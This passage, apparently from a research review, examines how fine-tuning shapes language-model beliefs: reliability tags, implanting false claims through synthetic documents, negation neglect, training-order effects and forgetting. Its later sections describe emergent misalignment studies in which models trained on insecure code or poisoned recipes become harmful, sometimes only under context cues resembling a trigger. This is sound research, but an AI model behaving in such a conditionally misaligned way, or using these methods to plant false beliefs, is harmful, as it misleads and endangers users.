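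The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 seeds. Each seed had its own aliases and tags and its own division of the people into groups, so the result can't be due to a particular string or set of people. Frequency can't explain it either, because the two tags had the same number of definitions and the model saw each definition equally often. The model also hadn't memorized one tag's definitions better, since its training loss was essentially the same for both.

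The researchers also asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, which training had not included. The model scored lower overall on these questions, but the gap between the tags was larger. In another variation, the researchers made the tags only partly reliable in the first stage. When each tag was right half of the time, the model treated them alike, and the gap grew as the tags became more reliable.

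At 95 percent reliability, however, the tag had too much influence. The model internalized definitions with the reliable tag that contradicted the answers more than definitions with the unreliable tag that agreed with them. An ideal learner would have done the opposite, because the answers about a person either all fit the definition or all contradict it. A single contradicting answer should therefore outweigh even a source that is right 95 percent of the time.

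Another result doesn't fit belief updating. On the naming question, the model did better with definitions that had a new tag than with those that had the reliable one. A belief-like learner should treat an unknown source as more reliable than one that was always wrong, but not more reliable than one that was always right. The researchers could not explain this result. When they trained the model on both stages together, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. Perhaps the first stage tied the reliable tag to the six trained questions, none of which asked for a name. Adding naming questions to that stage would test this.

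Implicit meta-learning occurred in several model families and with a second dataset about films and books. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at one billion parameters. A weak version appeared even in a small transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles, so the effect doesn't depend on knowledge from pretraining. It was reliable only when the person's name came last in the definition, as expected from the reversal curse, because the test questions go from the alias to the person.

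### How the tags might work

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be right. The first is gradient alignment. Let g_D be the gradient of the loss on a definition and g_Q the gradient of the loss on a question about the same person. A small training step on the definition with learning rate ε changes the loss on the question by about

−ε g_D · g_Q.

If the gradients for a definition and its related answer point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. Stochastic gradient descent with small batches tends to favor weights at which different examples have similar gradients. In the first stage, this similarity is useful for definitions with the reliable tag and harmful for the others.

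The researchers measured the gradients for the second-stage people before training on them. The gradients from definitions and questions were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag, as the hypothesis predicts. Larger batches weakened the effect, and using nearly the whole dataset as one batch eliminated it. But large batches lowered performance on everything, so that experiment doesn't settle the cause.

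The second explanation is selective retrieval. The model may store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, and learn in the first stage to draw mainly on the reliable ones when it answers. It would then store new definitions with the reliable tag in the form it already draws on. An attempt to read the tag from the model's activations failed, which is evidence against a version of this explanation in which the model checks the tag while answering.

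Neither explanation requires the model to represent the probability that a source is right. The experiment shows that a source's past reliability can affect later learning, as a belief-updating account predicts. But a bias in how gradient descent changes the weights may be enough to produce this effect.

### When training contradicts pretraining

Fine-tuning data can also conflict with what a model learned in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 synthetic documents for each of 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to an inverse cube law of gravity. Before training, they measured the probability the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. That probability predicted how well training implanted the claim, with an r² near 0.6 on most of their tests. The model's own plausibility ratings, from 1 to 10, predicted it less well.

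This fits belief updating, but it also fits simpler accounts, because gradient descent needs more steps to raise a very low probability. Comparing new documents with repeated ones separates these explanations better. With the number of training steps fixed, Slocum and colleagues could use considerably fewer different documents without weakening belief in the more plausible claims. But belief in one of the least plausible claims fell from 80 to 50 percent when they used 2,000 documents many times instead of 40,000 once. Variety therefore mattered most where the prior against the claim was strongest, as expected if copies add no evidence, although a drop for one claim is limited support.

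Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, found that models still got an average of 15 percent of training examples wrong across ten datasets after fine-tuning had converged. They list confident errors from pretraining as one of five causes. They identified questions that the original model answered wrongly with high confidence, gave it further pretraining on verified text about those subjects, and found that accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. This evidence is indirect, because the extra text might have helped even if the model had held no firm view. A better control would give the model the same amount of text about questions on which it had been wrong but unsure.

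A prior can also still affect behavior after it seems to have disappeared. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false information about capital cities. At the reported training dose, the models gave the false answer 95.8 to 100 percent of the time when asked directly. But in a card game whose choices depended on the capitals, false choices were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than in models trained on matched truthful data. Asking only the direct question would have suggested that training had completely replaced the earlier knowledge.

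### Apparent credibility and learned reliability

The result with tags suggests that models should learn more from documents that look trustworthy. Slocum and colleagues tested this by revising their synthetic documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to no one affiliated with an institution. The three versions implanted the claims about equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so reduced credibility may not have been the reason.

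Consistency made a much larger difference. The researchers began with poor documents that supported the claim only vaguely, contradicted parts of the intended story and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions or stating the claim more directly helped substantially, while making the documents more realistic helped much less. Both kinds of learner would benefit from the useful revisions, because these add statements that support the claim and remove ones that oppose it.

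The two studies are compatible if a model has to learn a source's reliability from whether other training data confirms its claims. In the experiment with tags, thousands of question-answer pairs provided this evidence. The experiment with synthetic documents provided none about institutions, because nothing else in the fine-tuning data confirmed or contradicted the documents' claims. Pretraining might have provided some, but in ordinary text the name of a famous university may be a poor guide to whether a statement is true.

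The amount of evidence could also have hidden an effect of source credibility. A source that is right 51 percent of the time adds only 0.04 to the log-odds of a claim, but 40,000 independent documents from such sources would add 1,600. That is enough to overwhelm almost any prior, so more credible sources could hardly make a difference. These documents weren't independent, however, because a language model wrote them all from one description of the false claim. A learner that accounted for their common origin would count them as little more than one document, and credibility should then matter a great deal. The lack of an effect is therefore consistent with a learner that weighs sources but treats the documents as independent, or with one that ignores sources altogether.

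An experiment with City 50337 could separate these possibilities. First, two invented survey firms would report distances for cities identified by their real names, one firm correctly and the other wrongly. Then the reliable firm would report distances for City 50337 that match Paris, and the unreliable firm would report an equal number that match Tokyo. A model that follows how often each city's distances appear should be split between the two, whereas one that has learned which firm is reliable should favor Paris. Researchers could then raise the unreliable firm's share of the reports to 80 percent and test whether the model still favors Paris. Other runs would swap the firms' roles, in case one firm's name suggests Paris.

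### Documents that label a claim false

The clearest sign that a claim is unreliable is a statement that it is false. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that told an invented story, such as Ed Sheeran winning the 100-meter gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, and repeatedly warned that it was false. The models then answered a broad range of questions as if the story were true. *Negation Neglect* reports that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's average belief rate across a set of such claims rose from 2.5 to 88.6 percent.

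The models recognized the claims as false when the same documents were in the prompt, so they can't have learned the claims because they failed to understand the warnings. The training loss may explain why they learned them anyway. Predicting that Sheeran won lowers the loss on every sentence of the story, and a warning elsewhere in the document doesn't change that. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had seen a milder form of the problem in a side experiment that skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model internalized the "is" definitions more than the "is not" definitions when asked for names, but not when asked about facts such as the country where a person lived.

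Some warnings may work better than others. In an informal follow-up on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan found that a plain statement that the document was false had little effect on models' belief in it. Belief fell significantly when the text instead attributed the story to a known fiction author or quoted a credible expert calling it false. The versions were about the same length. This could be a natural case of learned reliability, since pretraining gives a model many chances to learn that events in a novelist's stories don't appear in news reports or encyclopedias. However, a forum post with few details is weak evidence, and the expert's influence is hard to reconcile with the finding that prestigious names did little to strengthen implanted claims.

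*Negation Neglect* provides strong evidence that fine-tuning does not update beliefs according to what documents mean. A Bayesian learner that understood the warnings would not have moved from 2.5 to 88.6 percent. But the models applied the false claim to many different questions, as they would if they held a single value and used it throughout. A model can therefore pass tests of broad generalization even if it has adopted a value that the evidence, read correctly, rules out.

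## Changing the order of the training data

Researchers who train a model on conflicting evidence can shuffle the two sets of documents together or present one set before the other. For City 50337, they could train one model on distances from Paris and then distances from Tokyo, and a second model on the same examples with Tokyo first. They would then ask both models for the city's name, country and food.

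This tests exchangeability. If the order of the examples carries no information about z, an exact Bayesian learner gives the same answers after either sequence. The test would be much less sensitive if all the evidence pointed to Paris, because a learner could weigh early and late examples very differently and still be almost certain of Paris both times.

If the answers differ, the model isn't an exact Bayesian learner that ignores order, but it may still be close to one. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues this about examples in a prompt. Pretrained models' predictions generally depend on the order of those examples (a violation of exchangeability), but their total prediction loss can stay close to a Bayesian learner's. Researchers should therefore report the size of the difference, ideally as a share of the shift in log-odds that either set of evidence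 produces alone.

Matching answers after both orders are weak evidence by themselves, because a model that learned nothing about the city would also give them. The researchers first need to show that each set of evidence changes the answers when used alone. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models were insensitive to shuffled prompts, but this doesn't settle whether order matters in fine-tuning, where each example changes the weights that process the next one.

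### Why gradient descent depends on order

Two batches of examples, A and B, have losses L_A and L_B. The gradient g_A lists the slope of L_A for each weight. The Hessian H_A, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how those slopes change as the weights move. All are measured at the starting weights θ₀.

A step on A with learning rate η (the ε of earlier formulas) moves the weights to θ₀ − ηg_A. At this new point the gradient for B is no longer g_B but approximately g_B − ηH_B g_A. A step on B then gives

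θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A.

Training on B first gives the same expression with η²H_A g_B as the last term. Subtracting one from the other leaves

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

For smooth losses the error is of order η³. Mathematicians call the expression in parentheses a commutator or Lie bracket.

A coin with one head and one tail shows the effect. Suppose the model has a single weight w, its log-odds of heads, which starts at 0. If q is its probability of heads, the slope of the loss is q − 1 for a head and q for a tail, and the second derivative is q(1 − q) for both. At the start these are −0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. With η = 1, the formula predicts that training on the head first changes the final weight by

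0.25 × (−0.5) − 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.25

compared with training on the tail first. The actual steps come very close to this. The head raises w to 0.5, where q is 0.62, and the tail then lowers w by 0.62, to −0.12. In the other order w ends at 0.12, so the difference is −0.245. The model gives heads a probability of 47 percent if the tail came last and 53 percent if the head did. A Bayesian learner that started out indifferent between heads and tails would say 50 percent both times.

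The second flip has more influence because training on a head lowers the probability the model gives to tails, so a tail that comes next produces a larger gradient.

Long blocks make the effect much stronger. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on fifty heads and then fifty tails leaves this model with a 27 percent probability of heads, and the reverse order leaves it with 73 percent. The formula is inaccurate for such long blocks because the slopes and second derivatives change during training. If we treat each block as one step of size 5, the formula predicts a difference in w of −6.25, about three times the actual difference of −2.0.

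### How well the formula predicts real training

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used the formula to predict which order of two datasets would give a lower loss on a third kind of text. Multiplying the weight difference by the gradient for the third text, g_E, gives the predicted difference in loss:

η² g_E · (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

In 1,020 trials with Llama 3.2 1B, the sign of this number correctly predicted the better order 93 percent of the time after one step on each dataset, 81.5 percent after 20 steps and 65.3 percent after 50, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents usually takes far more than 50 steps, so the formula explains why order matters but does little to predict the outcome of a full experiment.

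In *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) trained seven models for one step on each of two tasks, in both orders, and compared the resulting difference in weights with the formula's prediction. When the training and the formula used the same small batches, the median ratio of measured to predicted difference was 1.002. The learning rate at which the difference reached 10 percent of the total change in weights varied by three orders of magnitude across models and pairs of tasks. Order can therefore matter in one experiment even if it was negligible in another that looks similar.

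The agreement disappeared when the researchers estimated the term from one sample of a task and trained on a different sample of it. The predicted and actual differences then had a median cosine similarity of 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.9987 when they used the same sample for both. Many of the planned learning rates fell outside the permitted range, so the overall result was invalid under the study's own rules. There is still no evidence that researchers can forecast an order effect without the actual training batches.

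The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning uses an optimizer such as AdamW, which keeps a running average of recent gradients, called momentum. With AdamW, Sweeney's predictions were right only 57.1 percent of the time after 20 steps. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, explains why. A gradient that enters the average at step r keeps acting on later steps, and by step K it has had a fraction

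1 − β^(K − r + 1)

of its full effect, where β sets how slowly the average changes. With β = 0.9 and 16 steps, this is 0.81 for the first gradient and 0.10 for the last. Momentum therefore weakens the very latest examples, the opposite of the effect in the coin example. It also makes the order difference proportional to η instead of η², so halving the learning rate only halves the difference instead of cutting it to a quarter.

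Momentum of this kind mainly affects the last twenty or so steps, so it can't explain a strong preference between two long blocks. Researchers can also remove it by resetting the optimizer between blocks. In *Process-Tensor Tomography of SGD*, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) gave copies of an image classifier different first steps and the same second steps. The copies' predictions moved further apart during the second steps, but resetting the optimizer between the first and second steps largely prevented this. A reset doesn't remove the η² term, because that term comes from the weights themselves.

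Even the random order within a block adds noise. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B with AdamW on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random orders for each. At the two higher learning rates, comparing one run of each mixture would have given the wrong sign for the difference between them 33 to 44 percent of the time. Detecting the difference reliably at the highest rate would take about 170 random orders per mixture, according to Sweeney's formula. A researcher who compared one Paris-first run with one Tokyo-first run could easily mistake this noise for an effect of block order.

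### When order changes what the model learns

Order can affect whether a network learns to solve new problems, as well as shift the balance toward recent examples. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on 0.3 percent of the possible problems in arithmetic modulo 9,973, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. With a fresh shuffle on every pass, accuracy on new problems was 0.30 percent after 5,000 passes. With either of two orders that stayed the same on every pass, it reached 99.5 percent in fewer than 700 passes. One of these two orders was an ordinary random shuffle. A third order, designed to work against learning, prevented it entirely.

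In this experiment, the network found a general rule when trained in one order but not in another. The same could happen with a hidden city. If a model answers "Tokyo" after one order and gives confused answers after the other, it may have found z only after the first order, and the comparison is then of little use for studying how the model weighs evidence. However, LeDoux's networks learned a single artificial task over hundreds of passes, so effects this large may not occur in a few passes of fine-tuning.

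*A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) reports a more typical effect from instruction tuning. It compares training on two sources in consecutive blocks, in both orders, with training on the same examples shuffled together. For one pair of sources, the model scored 7.75 percentage points higher on the target task after training in the better order than after training on the shuffled data. A map of how much each source helped the others could not generally predict such differences. In one case, the cause was simply that the model had trained on two sources with long answers and then wrote too much for a task whose answers averaged 1.4 words. A model that had just trained on replies in kilometers might likewise do badly on questions about food, whatever it had inferred about the city.

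### A trace of when the model learned something

Language models can retain information about the order in which they learned facts, even if no document mentions that order. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases and divided the people into six groups. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions and answers about these people, such as when someone was born. The model trained on one group after another, with five passes over each. The groups differed only in which people they contained and when the model was trained on them.

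After the sixth stage, the researchers asked the model what each alias meant, a question that training had not included. They averaged the model's internal activations over each group and projected the six averages onto a plane, where they lay almost on a straight line in the order of training. The researchers had built one axis of the plane from the difference between the first and last groups, so those two were likely to fall at opposite ends. But this choice did not determine the order of the other four, and the same order appeared in runs not used to build the axis.

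A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, could tell the first group from the last with over 90 percent accuracy when tested on people who were not in its training data. Neighboring groups were harder to tell apart. When the researchers mixed all the groups from the start, the probe did no better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The researchers also further fine-tuned a model trained on two groups in sequence to identify which stage an alias came from. It was right 79.8 percent of the time for aliases left out of this extra training. This shows that the model can use information about the training stage in its own computations, but the extra training may have taught it to use a signal that it otherwise does not use.

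Greater confidence about recent facts doesn't seem to explain the probe's success. The researchers balanced the groups on seven measures of the model's output, including its uncertainty, and separately on six simple properties of the activations. In most positions in the prompt, the probe still did about as well as one trained on an equally small random sample. Leftover momentum can't be the cause either, because the researchers reset the optimizer between stages, and they didn't use a learning-rate schedule.

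A group's position along the first-to-last axis mostly reflects how recently the model was trained on it. When the researchers trained on an old group again as a seventh stage, its average moved to the recent end. Fifteen passes over a group moved it further in that direction than five did. In another experiment, the seventh stage consisted of 30 passes over all six groups shuffled together. This made every group equally recent, but the probe still distinguished the first from the last about 63 percent of the time. In a version with more natural aliases and wording, accuracy fell from about 80 to about 60 percent.

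Later shuffled training therefore can't be relied on to erase the order of earlier training. But the facts in this study never contradicted one another, so it doesn't show whether a model is more likely to use the more recent of two conflicting facts. The signal of training order may also be weaker for City 50337, because distances from Paris and Tokyo would share one code name across both stages. When every person in the study appeared in both stages, with different questions in each, probes could identify a question's stage only about 60 percent of the time, and mixed training removed this signal completely.

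### Facts learned one after another

A new fact gives a model no reason to doubt an unrelated fact it learned earlier, so if the earlier fact becomes harder to recall, the cause is forgetting or interference rather than revision. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts in sequence, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. They taught each fact either by repeating one statement in two fixed formats or with 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

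After the twentieth fact, models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen, compared with 46 percent for models trained on varied examples. To find out whether the difference depended on how a model had learned the old facts or the new ones, the researchers varied the two separately. They taught a model one fact, then ten others, and tested it on the original. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over 24 original facts and three seeds.

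| Training on the original fact | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention by 37.6 percentage points on average. How the model had learned the original fact made no clear difference. The size of the weight changes, which the researchers did not control, may partly explain the gain in retention. Repeating one sentence for 24 steps changed the weights more than training on varied examples for the same number of steps.

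When a model trained by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact, the log-probability of the original statement still typically kept 69 percent of its increase from training. More than two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact. The new training had apparently changed what the model recalled when questioned more than it had erased the old fact. General damage to the models also contributed. Even with varied examples, training on twenty facts lowered the average score on unrelated questions from 81 to 62 percent.

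A model that answers "Tokyo" after training on Paris and then Tokyo may therefore have forgotten Paris without comparing the two sets. It might have forgotten Paris just as readily if the second set had been about something unrelated, such as Zorvathine.

### Forgetting, learning rates and a changing world

The learning-rate schedule can create an order effect or hide one. In the coin example, fifty heads followed by fifty tails left the model with a 27 percent probability of heads at a constant learning rate of 0.1. If the rate instead falls steadily from 0.2 to zero, the rates add up to the same total, but the heads receive three quarters of it, and the model ends with a 53 percent probability of heads. This schedule slightly more than cancels the preference for recent flips. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports a similar result for a simple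 model of gradient descent with a fixed amount of data for the target task. Saving all of that data for the end is best at a constant learning rate but may not be if the rate falls steeply. When two orders give the same answers, two opposite biases may have canceled out.

Favoring recent evidence can also be reasonable. Suppose the GPS company once used code 50337 for Paris and later reassigned it to Tokyo. A Bayesian learner that allowed for such changes would favor Tokyo because the Tokyo records are more recent. A fine-tuned model would need to know which examples came later and treat training order as evidence of when each record was true. It could get the order from the trace described in *Fresh in Memory*, but no one has shown that models use the trace for this. Models also don't always prefer newer information. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes cases in which a model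 gave an outdated fact by default but gave the newer one when the question included a cue about time.

Researchers can test for this belief by adding dates to the documents. For example, every distance from Paris could be dated 2031 and every distance from Tokyo 2035. The dates show which records are newer, so the order of training adds no information, and Bayes' rule again predicts the same answers after both orders. A model that infers a reassignment should name Paris for 2031 and Tokyo for 2035, whichever city's records it saw first. A model that has forgotten the first block should name the city from the second block for both years.

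### A design that separates the explanations

In the following design, P is a block of undated distances from Paris to known cities, and T is a block of the same size with distances from Tokyo. N is a neutral block, also of the same size, with distances for a different city code. M contains P and T shuffled together. The table shows what each account predicts for questions about City 50337 if no other account applies.

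| Training sequence | Updating that ignores order | Forgetting | Falling learning rate | Belief that the code changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, T compared with T, P | Same answers | Last city gains | First city gains | Last city gains |
| M alone | No order effect | No order effect | No order effect | No clear change to detect |
| P, N | Paris remains | Paris fades | Paris remains | Paris remains |
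| P, T, N compared with T, P, N | Same answers | Difference shrinks | Difference remains | Difference remains |
| P, T, M compared with T, P, M | Same answers | Difference shrinks | Most of the difference remains | Difference shrinks |

The neutral block best distinguishes forgetting from an inference that the code changed. Distances for another code are not evidence about City 50337, so training on them should not alter the answer of a model that made this inference. If the preference for the last city fades during this block, the model was probably forgetting.

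This kind of fading occurs in weights as well as in answers. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, trained pairs of models for one step on each of two sources, in opposite orders. Comparing the difference in their weights with the η² term correctly identified which model had followed which order in 92 percent of 72 cases. In a separate set of 20 runs, both models then trained on the same batches from a third source. In the 18 where the weight difference had initially pointed in the predicted direction, its size along that direction typically fell to 27 percent of the original after four updates, 14 percent after eight and 7 percent after sixteen. These were very short runs with plain gradient descent, so they don't indicate how long a neutral block needs to be. It would make sense to test the models several times during the block and plot the whole decline.

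The neutral data also need to be as varied as the evidence. O'Neill and colleagues' results suggest that a repetitive neutral block would cause more forgetting than a varied one, and a researcher could mistake the extra forgetting for weak evidence about Paris. It would help to use the same phrasings and number of known cities in every block, and to check that N changes the weights by about as much as T does.

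Training on M alone reveals any preference for Paris or Tokyo that doesn't depend on order, such as a prior. The result of this run should normally fall between those of the two ordered runs. If it falls well outside that range, training in blocks has changed how much the models learned, as in LeDoux's experiment, and the ordered runs are hard to interpret.

Two more runs, one on P alone and one on T alone, would show how strong each set of evidence is. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a similar check for prompts. It presents supporting evidence, equally strong opposing evidence, and then both, and measures whether the separate effects add up to the combined effect.

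The final mixed stage tests whether an order effect lasts once the recent evidence is balanced again. It can't distinguish forgetting from a belief in change, because both predict a smaller difference. A difference that survives many mixed passes could mean that the early blocks led the models to different solutions. However, *Fresh in Memory* found a faint trace of the training order after 30 passes, which suggests that some difference may persist without affecting the answers. Researchers should therefore judge this stage by the answers, not by whether a probe can still detect the original order.

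Each comparison of training orders should first use a constant learning rate, with the optimizer reset between blocks. Repeating the comparison with the usual decaying learning rate would then show how much of the effect depends on the schedule. Researchers should also run each sequence of blocks many times, shuffling the examples within blocks differently each time, and use another pair of cities in half of the runs so that the result doesn't depend on Paris and Tokyo.

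The questions should include held-out formats as well as distances. If the model's distance answers switch to Tokyo after the second block but its answers about food and language still fit Paris, the later training has changed a habit tied to the trained format, and the two kinds of answers don't depend on a single value of z. If all the answers switch together, the model may well hold one value that the second block replaced.

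## Similarity and association as rival explanations

When fine-tuning changes a model's answers to many kinds of question together, the answers may all depend on one value of the hidden variable z. They could also change together because the effect of training spreads to similar prompts, or because the model associates certain concepts with each other. Most of the evidence on these two rival explanations comes from studies of emergent misalignment, where z would be the character, or persona, of the assistant that wrote the training replies.

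### Distance from the training data

If harmful behavior spreads by similarity, researchers should be able to predict before training which prompts it will reach. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tests this on 12 combinations of six chat models and four harmful datasets: insecure code and bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. The test prompts were 822 real user requests from Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. The researchers chose requests that a chatbot could plausibly answer in a harmful way.

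Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's activations at the last token of every training and test prompt. The distance of a test prompt x from the training data is

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ),

where h(x) is the activation vector for x and μ is the average vector for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 0 to 100. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful replies, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning the correlation was only −0.07, so the closer prompts had not drawn more harmful replies from the start.

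The correlation of −0.73 was calculated from groups of prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the harmfulness in each group, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. A correlation of about −0.23 across individual prompts would be enough to produce −0.73 across groups of 20, and distance would then explain only about 5 percent of the variation in harmfulness from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from activations before fine-tuning, using 150 random directions instead of one distance, and explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation. The original representations therefore contain considerable information about where harm will appear, but a single distance may capture little of it.

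The correlation also depends on how distance is measured. For Gemma 3 27B trained on insecure code, Euclidean distance reversed the sign of the correlation because it mostly measured the length of the activation vectors. With the three advice datasets, closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a harmful reply and might explain the correlation. Open-endedness can't explain the result for insecure code, where it was not strongly related to closeness.

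The effects of small changes in wording are harder to predict. When the researchers added random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, harmfulness varied by 52 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. Distance predicted almost none of this variation, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' harmfulness scores predicted more of it, but those scores exist only after training. Swings this large are also hard to reconcile with a persona that is the same in every conversation, since a random token should not make a malicious character helpful.

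### The same content in another format

The researchers also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. One piece of bad medical advice was that anyone who starts a new exercise routine must wait six months to give blood. In the rewritten version, the assistant writes a program that applies the same false rule. They also turned insecure code into conversations in which the assistant recommends the insecure method. Training on the code format produced 52.5 percent less misalignment on average than training on the advice format. The similarity explanation predicts this difference because the test questions were conversational, like the advice.

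A learner that inferred a persona might show the same drop. Someone who gives a worried patient false advice is probably careless or malicious, but a program with a wrong rule may just contain a bug. Rewriting the advice as code could therefore weaken the evidence about the author's character, even though the medical error is the same. Testing both models on questions in code format would help separate these explanations. If similarity is responsible, the model trained on code should be more harmful on those questions. If the code is weaker evidence of bad character, that model should be less harmful in both formats.

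In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also found that format matters. They identified internal features that control misalignment, searched a million web documents for text related to those features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers based on them did. Both accounts can explain this, because questions and answers look more like the test than stories do, and they are also better evidence about the assistant's character than a story about someone else.

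### A persona with a context attached

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* concludes that these models have not acquired a general evil persona. It argues this mainly by comparing models fine-tuned on insecure code with the original models, which the researchers either instructed to be evil or showed eight examples of evil replies. The table gives the correlation between distance and harmfulness on 2,000 unfiltered prompts.

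| Model | Fine-tuned | Instructed to be evil | Shown evil replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.43 |

The evil instruction has no consistent effect, but its average correlation of −0.08 includes two strong correlations with opposite signs. In Olmo, the instruction produced as strong a pattern as fine-tuning did. The comparison also tests only one version of the persona hypothesis, because an instruction to be evil applies to every request in the conversation, whereas a persona inferred from insecure code might apply mainly to programming.

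A graded decline in harmful replies with distance from programming does not refute a latent persona, because a learner who has inferred one may be unsure how widely it applies. Suppose the learner is sure that the code's author is malicious, but thinks the malice is equally likely to extend one, two, three or four steps from programming. Within that range the author gives harmful replies 80 percent of the time, and never beyond it. The learner should then expect harmful replies 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the time at one, two, three and four steps.

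Harmless examples should narrow the range of situations in which the learner expects malicious behavior. Suppose that after training on insecure code, the learner considers "malicious everywhere" three times as probable as "malicious only in code", and that an assistant that is malicious everywhere still answers half of all ordinary questions harmlessly. Ten harmless answers to ordinary questions then change the odds from 3:1 to about 3:1,000. The learner should now expect good behavior in conversation and bad behavior in code.

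Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found behavior of this kind in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with harmless conversations. With 20 percent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time by default and 22.3 percent of the time when it had to format them as a Python string. Even training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, one of the original controls, made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts.

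A model can thus pass the standard questions and still misbehave in contexts that resemble its training. Either account can explain this, because a question about a fishing trip resembles the fish recipes and is also one where someone who poisons fish might act. Another result fits similarity better. Some models were trained with an instruction that made the bad behavior acceptable, and instructions of a similar form later triggered misalignment even when they meant the opposite. A learner that tied the persona to the instruction's meaning would not do this.

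### Linking concepts that occur together

Association can extend a behavior to questions that don't resemble the training prompts. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on facts about invented people. The training data included two facts for a fifth of the people, such as the city where they live and the language they speak, but only the first fact for the rest. The researchers tested whether the models could predict the missing fact.

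Real pairs of cities and languages reflect a causal connection, because people in Paris tend to learn French. The experiments also used scrambled pairs, in which Parisians might speak Japanese, and invented pairs that linked countries to programming languages, professions to colors, and sports to music. The table shows the average position of the "right" answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top and random ordering would average 4.5.

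| Model | City and language | Scrambled city and language | Country and programming language | Profession and color | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

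The models learned most of the arbitrary links too, often from as few as four people per pair. Huang and colleagues conclude that one mechanism produces both sound generalization and hallucination. Their explanation is the preference of gradient descent for weight tables with a small nuclear norm, the same preference that explained how empty statements can cure the reversal curse. A toy version has one person with both facts and one with only the first:

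| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Codes in Java | 1 | x |

The nuclear norm is again √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which is smallest at x = 1, so the model predicts that Raul codes in Java. This calculation does not depend on whether living in Paris causes anyone to use Java.

"Hallucination" is a harsh word for some of these answers. If all four Parisians in the data use Java, a learner that starts with five equally likely programming languages and applies the standard rule of adding one to each count will give Java a probability of 5/9 for the next Parisian. Predicting Java is therefore a reasonable inference from the data, even though it would be false of real Parisians. The scrambled languages are a better example of error, because the models already knew what people in Paris speak. All five models did worse on these pairs than on the real ones, and Qwen2 did no better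 than chance.

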